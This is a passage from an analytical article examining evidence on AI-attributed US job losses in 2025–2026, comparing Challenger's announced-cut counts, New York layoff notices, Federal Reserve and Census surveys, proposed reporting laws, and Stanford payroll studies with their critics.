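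Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, remained skeptical in August. He told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these companies were automating a lot of work. He thought many of the announcements were meant to impress investors.

Employers attributed 12,304 job cuts to AI in January and February 2026 and 75,410 in the three months after Block's announcement. Better AI tools could explain that increase, and so could executives having seen Block's share price jump. From June the monthly count fell, reaching 1,265 in October, although the tools kept improving. That decline is hard to explain if the count follows what AI can do. It fits somewhat better with companies learning that investors weren't impressed, but because only a handful of employers are behind each month's total, it could also be chance.

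## What official notices, employer surveys and other trackers find

Challenger counts only the job cuts that employers publicly attribute to AI. New York State, the Census Bureau and several Federal Reserve banks have asked employers directly about AI's effect on jobs, on layoff notices and in surveys. On New York's notices, employers attributed no layoffs to AI in the first year the state asked, but finance chiefs around the country expected AI to reduce US employment by about half a million jobs in 2026.

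### New York's layoff notices

In January 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told the state labour department to collect data on AI-related layoffs. The department added a question to its WARN notice form that March. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and name the technology responsible, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

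After nearly a year, New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting almost 28,300 workers. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reported that none of them listed AI as the reason. National Law Review found the same in May 2026. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 3 December 2026) also reported none for "the year since" the change, a period that may not include later notices from 2026.

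The 750 notices predate the spring of 2026, when Challenger's AI count peaked, but the contrast is still large. From July 2025 to February 2026, Challenger attributed 67,065 announced cuts to AI, or 11% of the national total.

Nobody ticked the box, so any employer that publicly blamed AI and filed a New York notice that year left AI out of the notice. That isn't always a contradiction. An empty box from Amazon would fit Andy Jassy's denial that AI drove the October cuts. An empty box from Oracle would be harder to explain, because the company wrote in its annual report that AI deployments "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*.

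Employers who leave the box empty may not know whether they have to answer, because New York changed the form but not the law behind it. National Law Review adds that the state hasn't clearly defined "technological innovation or automation", and that employers may wonder whether AI has to be the only cause or just one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

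Employers also have little reason to tick the box. Ticking it means naming the technology in a filing that reporters and unions can use, while leaving it blank attracts no attention. In the week Hochul announced the plan, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) pointed to this reluctance as an obstacle. Many layoffs, like those of the 12 Montefiore nurses, are also too small to require a filing.

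The zero could still be accurate if AI played no part in New York's mass layoffs, but a survey of businesses in the same area makes that less likely.

### The New York Fed's regional surveys

Every August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey whether they use AI and whether they have changed their workforce because of it. It publishes percentages and doesn't name the firms, so an employer can admit to an AI layoff without publicity.

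The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 4% of the service firms that used AI said they had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. No manufacturers said so in either year. More than a third of the service firms that used AI had retrained workers because of it.

AI use grew as well, from 40% of service firms to 61%. If firms that don't use AI made no AI layoffs, the share of all service firms that made them rose from about 0.4% to 2.4%. That is a sixfold increase, but these percentages are small and rounded, so the true increase could easily be half or twice as large. The New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) had reported "very few" AI layoffs. A year later they were still rare but had begun to rise.

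Some employers in the region say AI has led them to lay people off, even though no employer had said so on a New York notice. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the survey asked about roughly February to August 2026, mostly after the 750 notices, and included New Jersey. The layoffs may also have been too small to require a notice. But employers' reluctance to cite AI on a public form explains the difference at least as well.

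The survey counts firms, so it can't show how many people lost their jobs. A firm that let two bookkeepers go and a bank that dismissed 2,000 people would each count once. The survey also provides little evidence about what happens when companies use AI intensively. At the typical AI-using service firm, only 17% of workers used it, and three quarters of service firms described their investment in it as minimal to modest.

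### The Census Bureau's business survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is much larger and covers the whole country. It samples about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels, and each panel answers once every 12 weeks for a year. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the bureau added detailed questions on AI, which about 117,000 businesses answered, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

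*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper, reports that AI-related reductions in employment were rare, occurring in only 2% of firms. Its abstract gives this figure directly after one for businesses that use AI, so it is probably a share of AI users. In that case, since 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, about 0.4% of all firms had reduced employment because of it. If the 2% refers to all firms, the share among AI users could be as high as 11%.

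The low figures for AI use are partly due to the country's many small businesses. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50% to 60% even without weighting.

Firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in running it were also more likely to have reduced employment. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to smaller headcounts once the economists accounted for those two factors. This makes sense because a company that rebuilds its billing department around AI can decide how many people the department needs, while an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot may save an hour. These results don't prove that AI caused the reductions, since a company already trying to cut costs might buy more AI and employ fewer people.

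The 2% figure probably understates the share of workers whose employers reduced staff because of AI. Large companies use AI more and in more departments, but each counts as one firm. Some of the reductions may have come from attrition instead of layoffs.

Only about 10% of businesses responded. A sample of 117,000 keeps random error small, but it doesn't correct for bias if businesses that answer government surveys differ from those that ignore them. The results are also dated for a technology that changes this fast, since the employment questions came before the surge in AI-attributed cuts in spring 2026. AI use rose little over the following months, staying between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

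That is far below the New York Fed's 61%. The Fed asked about the previous six months and the Census Bureau about the previous two weeks, and the Fed surveys one region with many knowledge-intensive businesses. The Fed places its result near the top of the range that studies have found. But in both surveys, only a small minority of employers say they have cut staff because of AI.

### The survey of finance chiefs

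Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta asked finance chiefs to estimate the size of AI's effect, so theirs is the only one of these surveys whose result is a number of jobs.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 734 executives in 48 states. The main survey ran from 11 November to 16 December 2025, and a supplementary one ran until mid-January, according to an earlier account of the results, *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Executives reported how much AI had changed their company's total employment in 2025 and how much they expected AI to change it in 2026.

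The surveyed companies reported that AI had almost no effect on employment in 2025. For 2026, companies with 500 or more employees expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7%, while smaller companies expected a slight increase. The researchers weighted the answers to match the mix of firms in the US economy and applied the results to official employment figures. This gave a projected net loss of 501,836 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the workforce.

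| Sector | Expected change in jobs due to AI in 2026 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill services | −271,290 | −443,692 to −98,888 |
| Finance | −111,243 | −148,024 to −74,462 |
| Low-skill services | −61,638 | −209,484 to +86,208 |
| Manufacturing and construction | −57,665 | −124,403 to +9,072 |
| Total | −501,836 | −741,394 to −262,279 |

The confidence intervals show how much the estimates could be off because they come from a sample of firms. The intervals for low-skill services and for manufacturing and construction include zero, so the survey doesn't establish an expected loss in either group. High-skill services and finance account for about three quarters of the total.

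The total also depends on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. Executives chose from bands, such as a decrease of 1% to 5%, and the researchers generally used the middle of the band. If 23% of large companies chose that band and the rest reported no change, this method would give an average decrease of 0.7%, which is what large companies expected. But if those companies all meant a decrease of 1%, the true average would be about 0.2%, and if they all meant 5%, about 1.2%. The confidence intervals don't account for this error.

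Challenger counted 142,393 AI job cuts from January to November 2026, less than a third of the survey's figure of 501,836. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that Challenger misses most AI job losses. Finance chiefs were forecasting changes in headcount, which include posts that companies leave empty and subtract any jobs that AI adds. Challenger counts only announced cuts and subtracts nothing. Actual losses could be higher than the forecasts, which date from before Block's layoffs and much of the improvement in AI agents in 2026, or lower, since managers' expectations of new technology are often wrong.

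The survey is a poor guide to the companies that contribute most to Challenger's count. Baslandze and colleagues wanted to measure AI's effect on typical companies, not on the few that develop it or build its infrastructure. When they gave larger firms more weight, they also capped each firm's employment at the 95th percentile so that a few extreme answers wouldn't distort the results. The cap is sensible for their purpose, but it limits how much a company the size of Amazon, which can dominate Challenger's AI count for a year, could affect the estimate.

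Press coverage also changed the survey's meaning. Fortune (2026) reported that 44% of finance chiefs planned "some AI-related job cuts", but the figure comes from an open question about which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. Half the companies answered that it wouldn't replace any, 6% were unsure, and 44% gave answers indicating some replacement. A finance chief who wrote "data entry" might have been planning to lay off clerks or to give them other work. Companies that expected AI to replace roles did report modest AI-related declines in employment on average, so the answers are related to job losses, but 44% isn't the share of companies planning cuts.

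### Other layoff trackers

Several websites keep their own lists of AI layoffs. Duarte (2025) maintains the *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* for Programs.com, a directory of degree courses, including courses in AI. By 2 October 2026, the list had recorded more than 170,000 employees affected that year, more than 40% above Challenger's figure of 120,136 through September.

Duarte reviewed company disclosures, earnings calls and major media reports for layoffs in which someone directly named AI or automation as a driver. This test is broader than Challenger's because AI only has to be one of the drivers, while Challenger seems to assign each announcement to one main reason. It also counts ordinary automation, though this probably adds little, since Challenger's own automation category is small.

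How a tracker treats a few large companies matters more. Challenger didn't list Amazon's January 2026 cuts under AI, and listing them there would alone account for about a third of the gap between the two totals. Counting workers abroad can have a similar effect. Tech.co notes in its own list that Oracle's cuts were spread around the world, so a tracker of American job losses should include only some of them.

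Lists like Tech.co's can also present forecasts as completed layoffs. Tech.co includes Amazon among companies that "have replaced workers with AI", but the evidence it quotes is Jassy's memo about what Amazon expected to happen.

Unlike Challenger's tally, these lists let a reader look up a named company, find its statement and disagree with the classification. But they aren't independent confirmation of Challenger's total, since they draw on many of the same announcements. All of them will include companies that exaggerate AI's role, and will probably miss companies that keep quiet about it.

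### Laws that would require employers to report

Lawmakers have proposed replacing this patchwork with mandatory reports. Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI's effects on work in the year to 15 March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. The table shows the main reporting proposals, including three in New York.

| Law or bill | Who would report | What they would report | Status |
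|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Large companies and federal agencies, every quarter | Layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI, and AI-related hiring and retraining | Before Congress |
| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, every year | Estimates of jobs and hours lost or gained, and posts left unfilled, due at least partly to AI | Passed by the legislature, unsigned in early September 2026 |
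| Senate Bill 8928 (New York) | Employers reducing their workforce under the state WARN law | Whether AI or automation was a factor | Introduced in January 2026 |
| Automation displacement protection act (New York) | Employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state | Jobs or hours lost wholly or substantially because of AI or other automation | Proposed in 2026 |
| SB 951 (California) | Employers filing WARN notices | Mass layoffs, relocations and terminations caused by AI or other automated technology | Signed, takes effect in July 2027 |
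| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | Employers filing WARN notices | Whether cuts are connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 5 November 2025. The labour department would collect the reports, which MeriTalk describes as quarterly, and publish the results. "Good policy starts with good data," Warner said (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

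New York's AI Labor Information Act has gone further, passing both houses in the end-of-session rush, as Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reported in June. Its sponsors and labour leaders urged Hochul to sign it in New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Lawmakers were still waiting for her to act on 4 September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Giella didn't include it among the state laws in force or signed by December.

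New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would produce a very different number from Challenger's. It would require employers to estimate how many people they displaced "due in full or in part" to AI. If AI contributed a little to a decision to cut 500 jobs, all 500 could count. The bill also doesn't limit the estimates to jobs in New York. A public company with one office in Manhattan could reasonably report layoffs in Texas or India, unless the labour department's form excludes them. Foreign jobs would then make New York's total hard to interpret, as they do Challenger's.

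The other New York bills rely on layoff notices. Senator Cooney's bill, also called *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would write the disclosure into the state's WARN law, which should settle whether employers must answer. The automation displacement protection act would also require employers that answer yes to identify the AI supplier and the tasks the AI will take over, and to give affected workers a 90-day transition period with either continued pay or retraining.

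California's SB 951 is more likely to produce useful figures, because many of the technology companies that have blamed AI for job cuts employ people there. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and the state will publish a summary of technological job displacement every quarter. The law leaves the state's 60-day notice period, penalties and size thresholds unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so smaller layoffs will still go unreported.

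### Whether reporting rules encourage silence

Andy Challenger has warned that regulation could make companies more guarded about AI. For example, a company might tell investors that AI has allowed it to cut 1,000 jobs but not mention AI in its layoff notice. A lawyer could advise the company to change the notice or to stop crediting AI in public. If it stopped, Challenger's AI count would be 1,000 lower, even though the same people would lose their jobs.

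New York's first year fits part of this warning, because employers didn't use the box. But the box didn't stop companies from naming AI elsewhere, as employers across the country attributed far more cuts to AI in the year after New York introduced it than in the year before. This is a weak test, because the box had no clear legal force and a company that ignored it risked little.

Stricter rules haven't had time to show an effect. Procter & Gamble and Allstate named AI in November 2026, after Connecticut's law took effect and Newsom signed California's, but neither company is based in either state, and California's law won't apply until July 2027.

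The more a rule requires of employers that admit to AI layoffs, the more it should encourage them to stay silent. Under New York's automation displacement protection act, an employer that admits to replacing people with AI would owe them a 90-day transition, so it would have a strong reason to call the same cuts a restructuring. The bill tries to counter this with fines of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations, but the state would first have to show that AI was a substantial cause of the cuts. Block's case suggests this would be hard even with access to a company's own figures.

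The AI Labor Information Act carries less of this risk. It would fine employers up to $500 a day for not reporting, with 90 days to correct the problem, but wouldn't charge them for reporting a high number. The state would publish totals by industry, region and business size. This is closer to the New York Fed's approach, which has led some employers to admit to AI layoffs. But an employer could report zero every year, which would be hard to disprove, and the bill doesn't provide for audits.

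The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* contains a more basic objection to the act. The council, which has more than 3,200 members, argues that employers can't separate AI's effect from restructuring and changes in the economy, and calls any attempt to do so "statistically speculative". It has a point, especially about large layoffs with several causes, but the objection applies just as much to companies' public claims. An employer that can't estimate how many jobs it cut because of AI has no good basis for telling investors that AI made its layoffs possible, and Challenger has no better information than the employer.

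Reporting rules could therefore improve the evidence even if they make Challenger's AI total smaller. Some companies would stop naming AI to hide its role, which would lose information, while others would stop because they had exaggerated it. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the total alone, but from July 2027 anyone will be able to compare a company's California notices with what it told investors about the same layoffs.

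## Jobs that disappear without a layoff

New York's form, California's new law and Challenger's tally all cover jobs that an employer ends. An employer can also leave posts empty when staff leave, or choose not to create new ones. It then has no layoff to announce, but it employs fewer people than it otherwise would have.

### Posts that nobody fills

Suppose a company has 200 people in customer support, and 3% of them leave each month. If it buys software that answers routine questions and stops replacing those who leave, it will have about 139 support staff after a year. JOLTS would record most of the 61 departures as ordinary quits, and Challenger would record none of them.

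Employers can also hire fewer graduates, drop a planned post before advertising it, or end an agency's contract. When a bank stops using an outside call centre, its own headcount stays the same. The call centre may then lay people off, but it will probably give the lost contract as the reason, which Challenger counts separately from AI.

A small drop in hiring can outweigh the announced cuts. US employers made 63.0 million hires in 2025. If AI had reduced hiring by 1%, employers would have made 630,000 fewer hires, more than three times the 191,961 cuts behind the Russian headlines. The number of jobs lost would be smaller, since employers sometimes fill the same post more than once a year.

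AI can make jobs disappear without layoffs even if it can't do the work. NPower (2026), a charity that trains people for technology jobs, reported on four discussions with employers in November 2025. Many companies weren't sure which jobs AI would change and had fewer middle managers to train beginners, so they were choosing experienced staff and contractors over junior staff. An executive at a staffing firm said AI hadn't replaced people because companies "have not figured out how to do that". Some junior posts also turned into contract work instead of disappearing.

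Challenger counts announced hiring plans as well as job cuts, but the plans don't show how many posts employers have left unfilled. By the end of November 2026, employers had announced plans to hire 678,188 people that year, 36% more than in 2025, according to Human Resources Director. About 487,400 of those jobs, or 72%, were seasonal. Seasonal jobs at the US Postal Service and DHL Supply Chain made up 17,000 of November's 22,884 planned hires. Even with the seasonal jobs, the year's plans amount to about 1% of the hires that employers normally make in eleven months, so graduate hiring could fall sharply without affecting them.

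### The Stanford payroll studies

Payroll records are a better source because they show who is working whether or not an employer announces anything. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for companies with more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of those companies from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the companies in the set had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

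Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched job titles to occupations and gave each occupation a score for AI exposure, meaning how much of its work current AI could do or assist with. The scores come from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues and are based on the language model GPT-4's ratings of individual work tasks. Brynjolfsson's team then divided the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software developers and customer service representatives have high scores, and nursing aides have low ones.

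Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110 young workers in them for every 100 at the start. There were 89, which is 19% fewer.

Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group. The title of the economists' 12 August 2026 summary begins with *No Widespread Displacement* and then gives the 19% gap.

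This gap came from hiring, so almost none of it would appear in a count of layoffs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs, voluntarily or not, fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

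### The comparison within companies

The 19% figure is the latest of three that the Stanford economists have published, and readers of news reports can easily mistake the three figures for a single series.

| Version | Data up to | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Exposed and less exposed young workers, allowing for changes at each company | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | The same | 16% |
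| August 2026 | June 2026 | Exposed and less exposed young workers, with no adjustment | 19% |

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) arrives at the 16% using a statistical model that removes any change affecting all of a company's staff in a given month. If a retailer stops hiring because borrowing has become expensive, and its numbers of young programmers and young warehouse workers fall at the same rate, the model shows no AI effect. It shows one only if the number of programmers falls faster. But that faster fall could have a cause other than AI, such as a cancelled software project.

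The 2026 version puts the unadjusted comparison first because it requires no modelling choices. By that measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later, a rise of four percentage points. The 13% figure comes from a different measure, so comparing it with 19% would overstate the rise as six points.

The within-company results became less certain in the same version, after the economists improved how they matched jobs to occupations. The results still pointed to a decline among exposed young workers, but their precision depended on which companies the sample included. This is a real weakness, because the within-company comparison was the best protection against the possibility that exposed young people just work for companies that are doing badly.

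### Automating work and assisting with it

An exposure score doesn't show whether anyone uses AI for the work. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a campaign group's review of research, objects that AI models often assign the scores, and that employers won't necessarily replace workers just because AI can do some of their tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. These records separate requests that hand over a task from requests for help with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over. It didn't show the same decline where people mostly wanted help, and workers over 40 did slightly better in those occupations. This is probably the study's best evidence that AI itself plays a part, since a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously depend on how people use a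 chatbot. But it relies on an AI model to classify the conversations, another practice TechEquity criticises.

### How a 19% gap fits with stable employment

Suppose 100 young people have jobs, 50 in occupations exposed to AI and 50 in other occupations. Employers then fill five fewer exposed jobs, and the five people who would have had them become electricians. That leaves 45 people in exposed jobs and 55 in the others. Exposed employment is 18% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other occupations, but all 100 people are still working. Each person who switches widens the gap twice, because one group shrinks and the other grows.

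The ADP figures for workers aged 22 to 25 fall somewhere between this example and a pure loss of jobs. The table starts with 100 of these workers in November 2022.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Three less exposed groups | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 | 110 |

Young workers' total employment fell by only about 2%, because growth in jobs less exposed to AI made up for most of the decline. The difference between 98 and 110 can be read as 12 missing jobs only if the less exposed occupations would have grown just as fast anyway. If some people took less exposed jobs because they couldn't find exposed ones, AI's effect on total employment is smaller than 12 jobs.

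Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Even if 12 of every 100 jobs in this age group are missing, that is at most about 1.2% of the sample's total employment, a loss that growth among older workers easily hides.

Industries can shrink unnoticed in the same way. Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026) reported that the information sector lost 23,000 jobs in August 2026 while the overall economy gained 162,000.

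### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

Two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, have argued in detail that AI didn't cause the decline reported in the 2025 versions of the Stanford study. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer, but their argument doesn't depend on the company's own data.

*Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet, reports that almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT came out. For AI to have caused that, companies would have had to test the technology, redesign the work and change their hiring in that time. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses even planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

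Job advertisements for the most exposed occupations had also peaked in March and April 2022, well before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations were in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% of those in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty.

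A general hiring freeze automatically shrinks the youngest age group. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and a year in which nobody is hired or laid off. By the end of the year there are no 22-year-olds, so the 22-to-25 group is 25% smaller. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. A large fall in employment among young workers therefore doesn't show that employers chose to do without beginners in particular.

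Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. When they split occupations by interest-rate sensitivity, the most exposed young workers did worse than average in both halves. In the August version, allowing for interest rates barely changed the result.

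This reply is weaker than it looks. The measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies. A better argument is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

The Stanford economists largely conceded the criticism about timing. When they allowed for changes at each company, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 also fits better with the time companies need to adopt new software. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other studies found similar effects on young exposed workers in the US and UK "beginning in 2022". Effects that early are hard to attribute to ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November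 that year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed the point about hiring freezes by looking at groups that should be less sensitive to them. They found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work at different ages. The age arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain part of it.

Another objection is that technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. Excluding computer occupations leaves the estimate for young workers almost unchanged, and excluding technology companies reduces it only slightly.

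But other office jobs could have had the same boom and slump. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022, the first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom. The remaining 17 took exposed employment below its 2018–2019 relative level, which a return to normal wouldn't do.

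### Remote work, education and the national figures

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that studies of AI and junior hiring may actually be measuring the effects of remote work. The jobs most exposed to AI can often be done from home, and employers may be less willing to hire beginners they can't train in person. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, they found that the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

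In the ADP data, the adjustment only slightly narrowed the gap in employment growth between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations. Their employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth before the adjustment, and by 15.2 points less after it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the different data, and neither study can show which data are better.

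Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a much bigger difference, cutting the 17.9-point gap to 9.1 points. The smaller number is closer to AI's effect if young graduates have done badly because the pandemic disrupted their education. But if they have done badly because AI is good at the kind of knowledge taught at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The ADP sample also may not represent the country well, because it has too many large companies and too many people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the survey, where the margin of error included zero.

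The two sources showed similar gaps for information, finance and professional services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differed mainly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights the survey. The gap therefore looks fairly reliable in the kinds of offices where people use AI most, but applying the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs would be a mistake.

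### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs* that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic growth, and that AI "may be to blame". The estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped found.

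The calculation projects the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to 2026. On that path there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are actually about 31.9 million. The difference is 1.5 million, or 4.5% of the expected number.

Most of these jobs were never created. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. If white-collar employment had stayed at its April 2023 level, the gap would still be about 800,000. According to the report, the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off.

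The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the expected number for 2026 is 1% too high, the gap shrinks by 334,000, or more than a fifth. Extending the old trend also assumes that nothing else would have slowed the growth of office work after 2019. An ageing workforce or a shift in spending towards health care could have done so.

The researchers don't estimate how much of the 1.5 million is due to AI. They warn that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may also have contributed, the same rival explanations that the Stanford economists face. Without an estimate of those effects, AI's share could be anything from almost none to most of the gap. Adding the 1.5 million to Challenger's total would also count some jobs twice, because white-collar jobs that employers have announced and cut are already missing from the 2026 figure.

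### Goldman Sachs's estimates

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* on 4 December that economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs of the investment bank Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026.

That number, like Challenger's, counts what companies said and doesn't estimate AI's effect. Challenger's total for the same period was 193,226, about 15,000 lower. The two counts nearly match for October, at 1,200 and 1,265, so the difference must come from earlier months.

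In June, Goldman used a model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Over a year, that would amount to 132,000 jobs, or less than 0.1% of US payroll employment. Challenger's AI count averaged about 13,300 a month from January to September, but the similarity doesn't corroborate either figure, because Goldman's is net, like the finance chiefs' forecast.

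In the December note, Dong and Briggs also estimated a much larger effect in the other direction, with construction employment linked to data centres 319,000 higher than it would have been if it had followed the wider construction trend since 2022. Like the estimate of missing white-collar jobs, this figure depends on the trend used for comparison. Lichtenberg adds that these jobs end when the building is finished. They also do little for a graphic designer who can't find work, even if they keep total employment up.

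Total employment was no longer growing by late 2026. Lichtenberg reported that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised the two previous months down by a combined 78,000. This makes it less certain that growth in other jobs will make up for those lost to AI, though one weak month doesn't show that AI was responsible.

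Goldman's economists have become more confident that AI is affecting some workers. They see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and weaker payroll growth in non-manufacturing sectors where companies use more AI. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an August report by the bank that called the effects on hiring "clearly visible" but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

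The bank expects more layoffs later. Briggs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If they do so again, AI's effect would show up mainly in hiring for now and in layoffs during the next recession. It would then be even harder to tell whether AI or falling sales caused the layoffs. In November the bank predicted another year of little hiring and few layoffs, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

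### Studies that find little overall effect

Several studies have found little effect of AI on total employment, but most are compatible with a decline among young workers. *AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), written for the European Central Bank, described the overall effect as "muted so far" but also found a large difference between occupations.

Moder and Pommer grouped US occupations by the risk that AI will replace workers rather than help them. Programmers and computer science teachers, for example, are equally exposed to AI, but programmers are at higher risk because AI can more easily help with teaching than replace it. From 2019 to 2025, employment in high-risk occupations fell by more than 4% on average, while employment in low-risk occupations grew by 13%. After allowing for differences between industries, Moder and Pommer put the gap at about 15 percentage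 points.

Half of that period came before ChatGPT was released. The gap widened faster afterwards, but Moder and Pommer didn't measure whether employers in the high-risk occupations had adopted AI. Their method compares groups of occupations, so it can't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. The same gap would appear whether AI destroyed high-risk jobs or people moved into low-risk ones.

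Iscenko and Curto Millet report that in 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible break in overall employment trends since ChatGPT's release. The Stanford economists also found no widespread displacement. The Yale finding predates the surge in AI-attributed cuts in spring 2026 and most of that year's improvement in AI agents, so it provides little evidence about what has happened since.

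A Danish study that Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite challenges the Stanford results more directly. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had no measurable effect on individual workers' earnings or hours. Early-career employment had fallen in Denmark too, but comparing workplaces showed that AI wasn't the cause. American employers may behave differently, but the Danish result shows that employment of young workers in exposed jobs can fall for other reasons.

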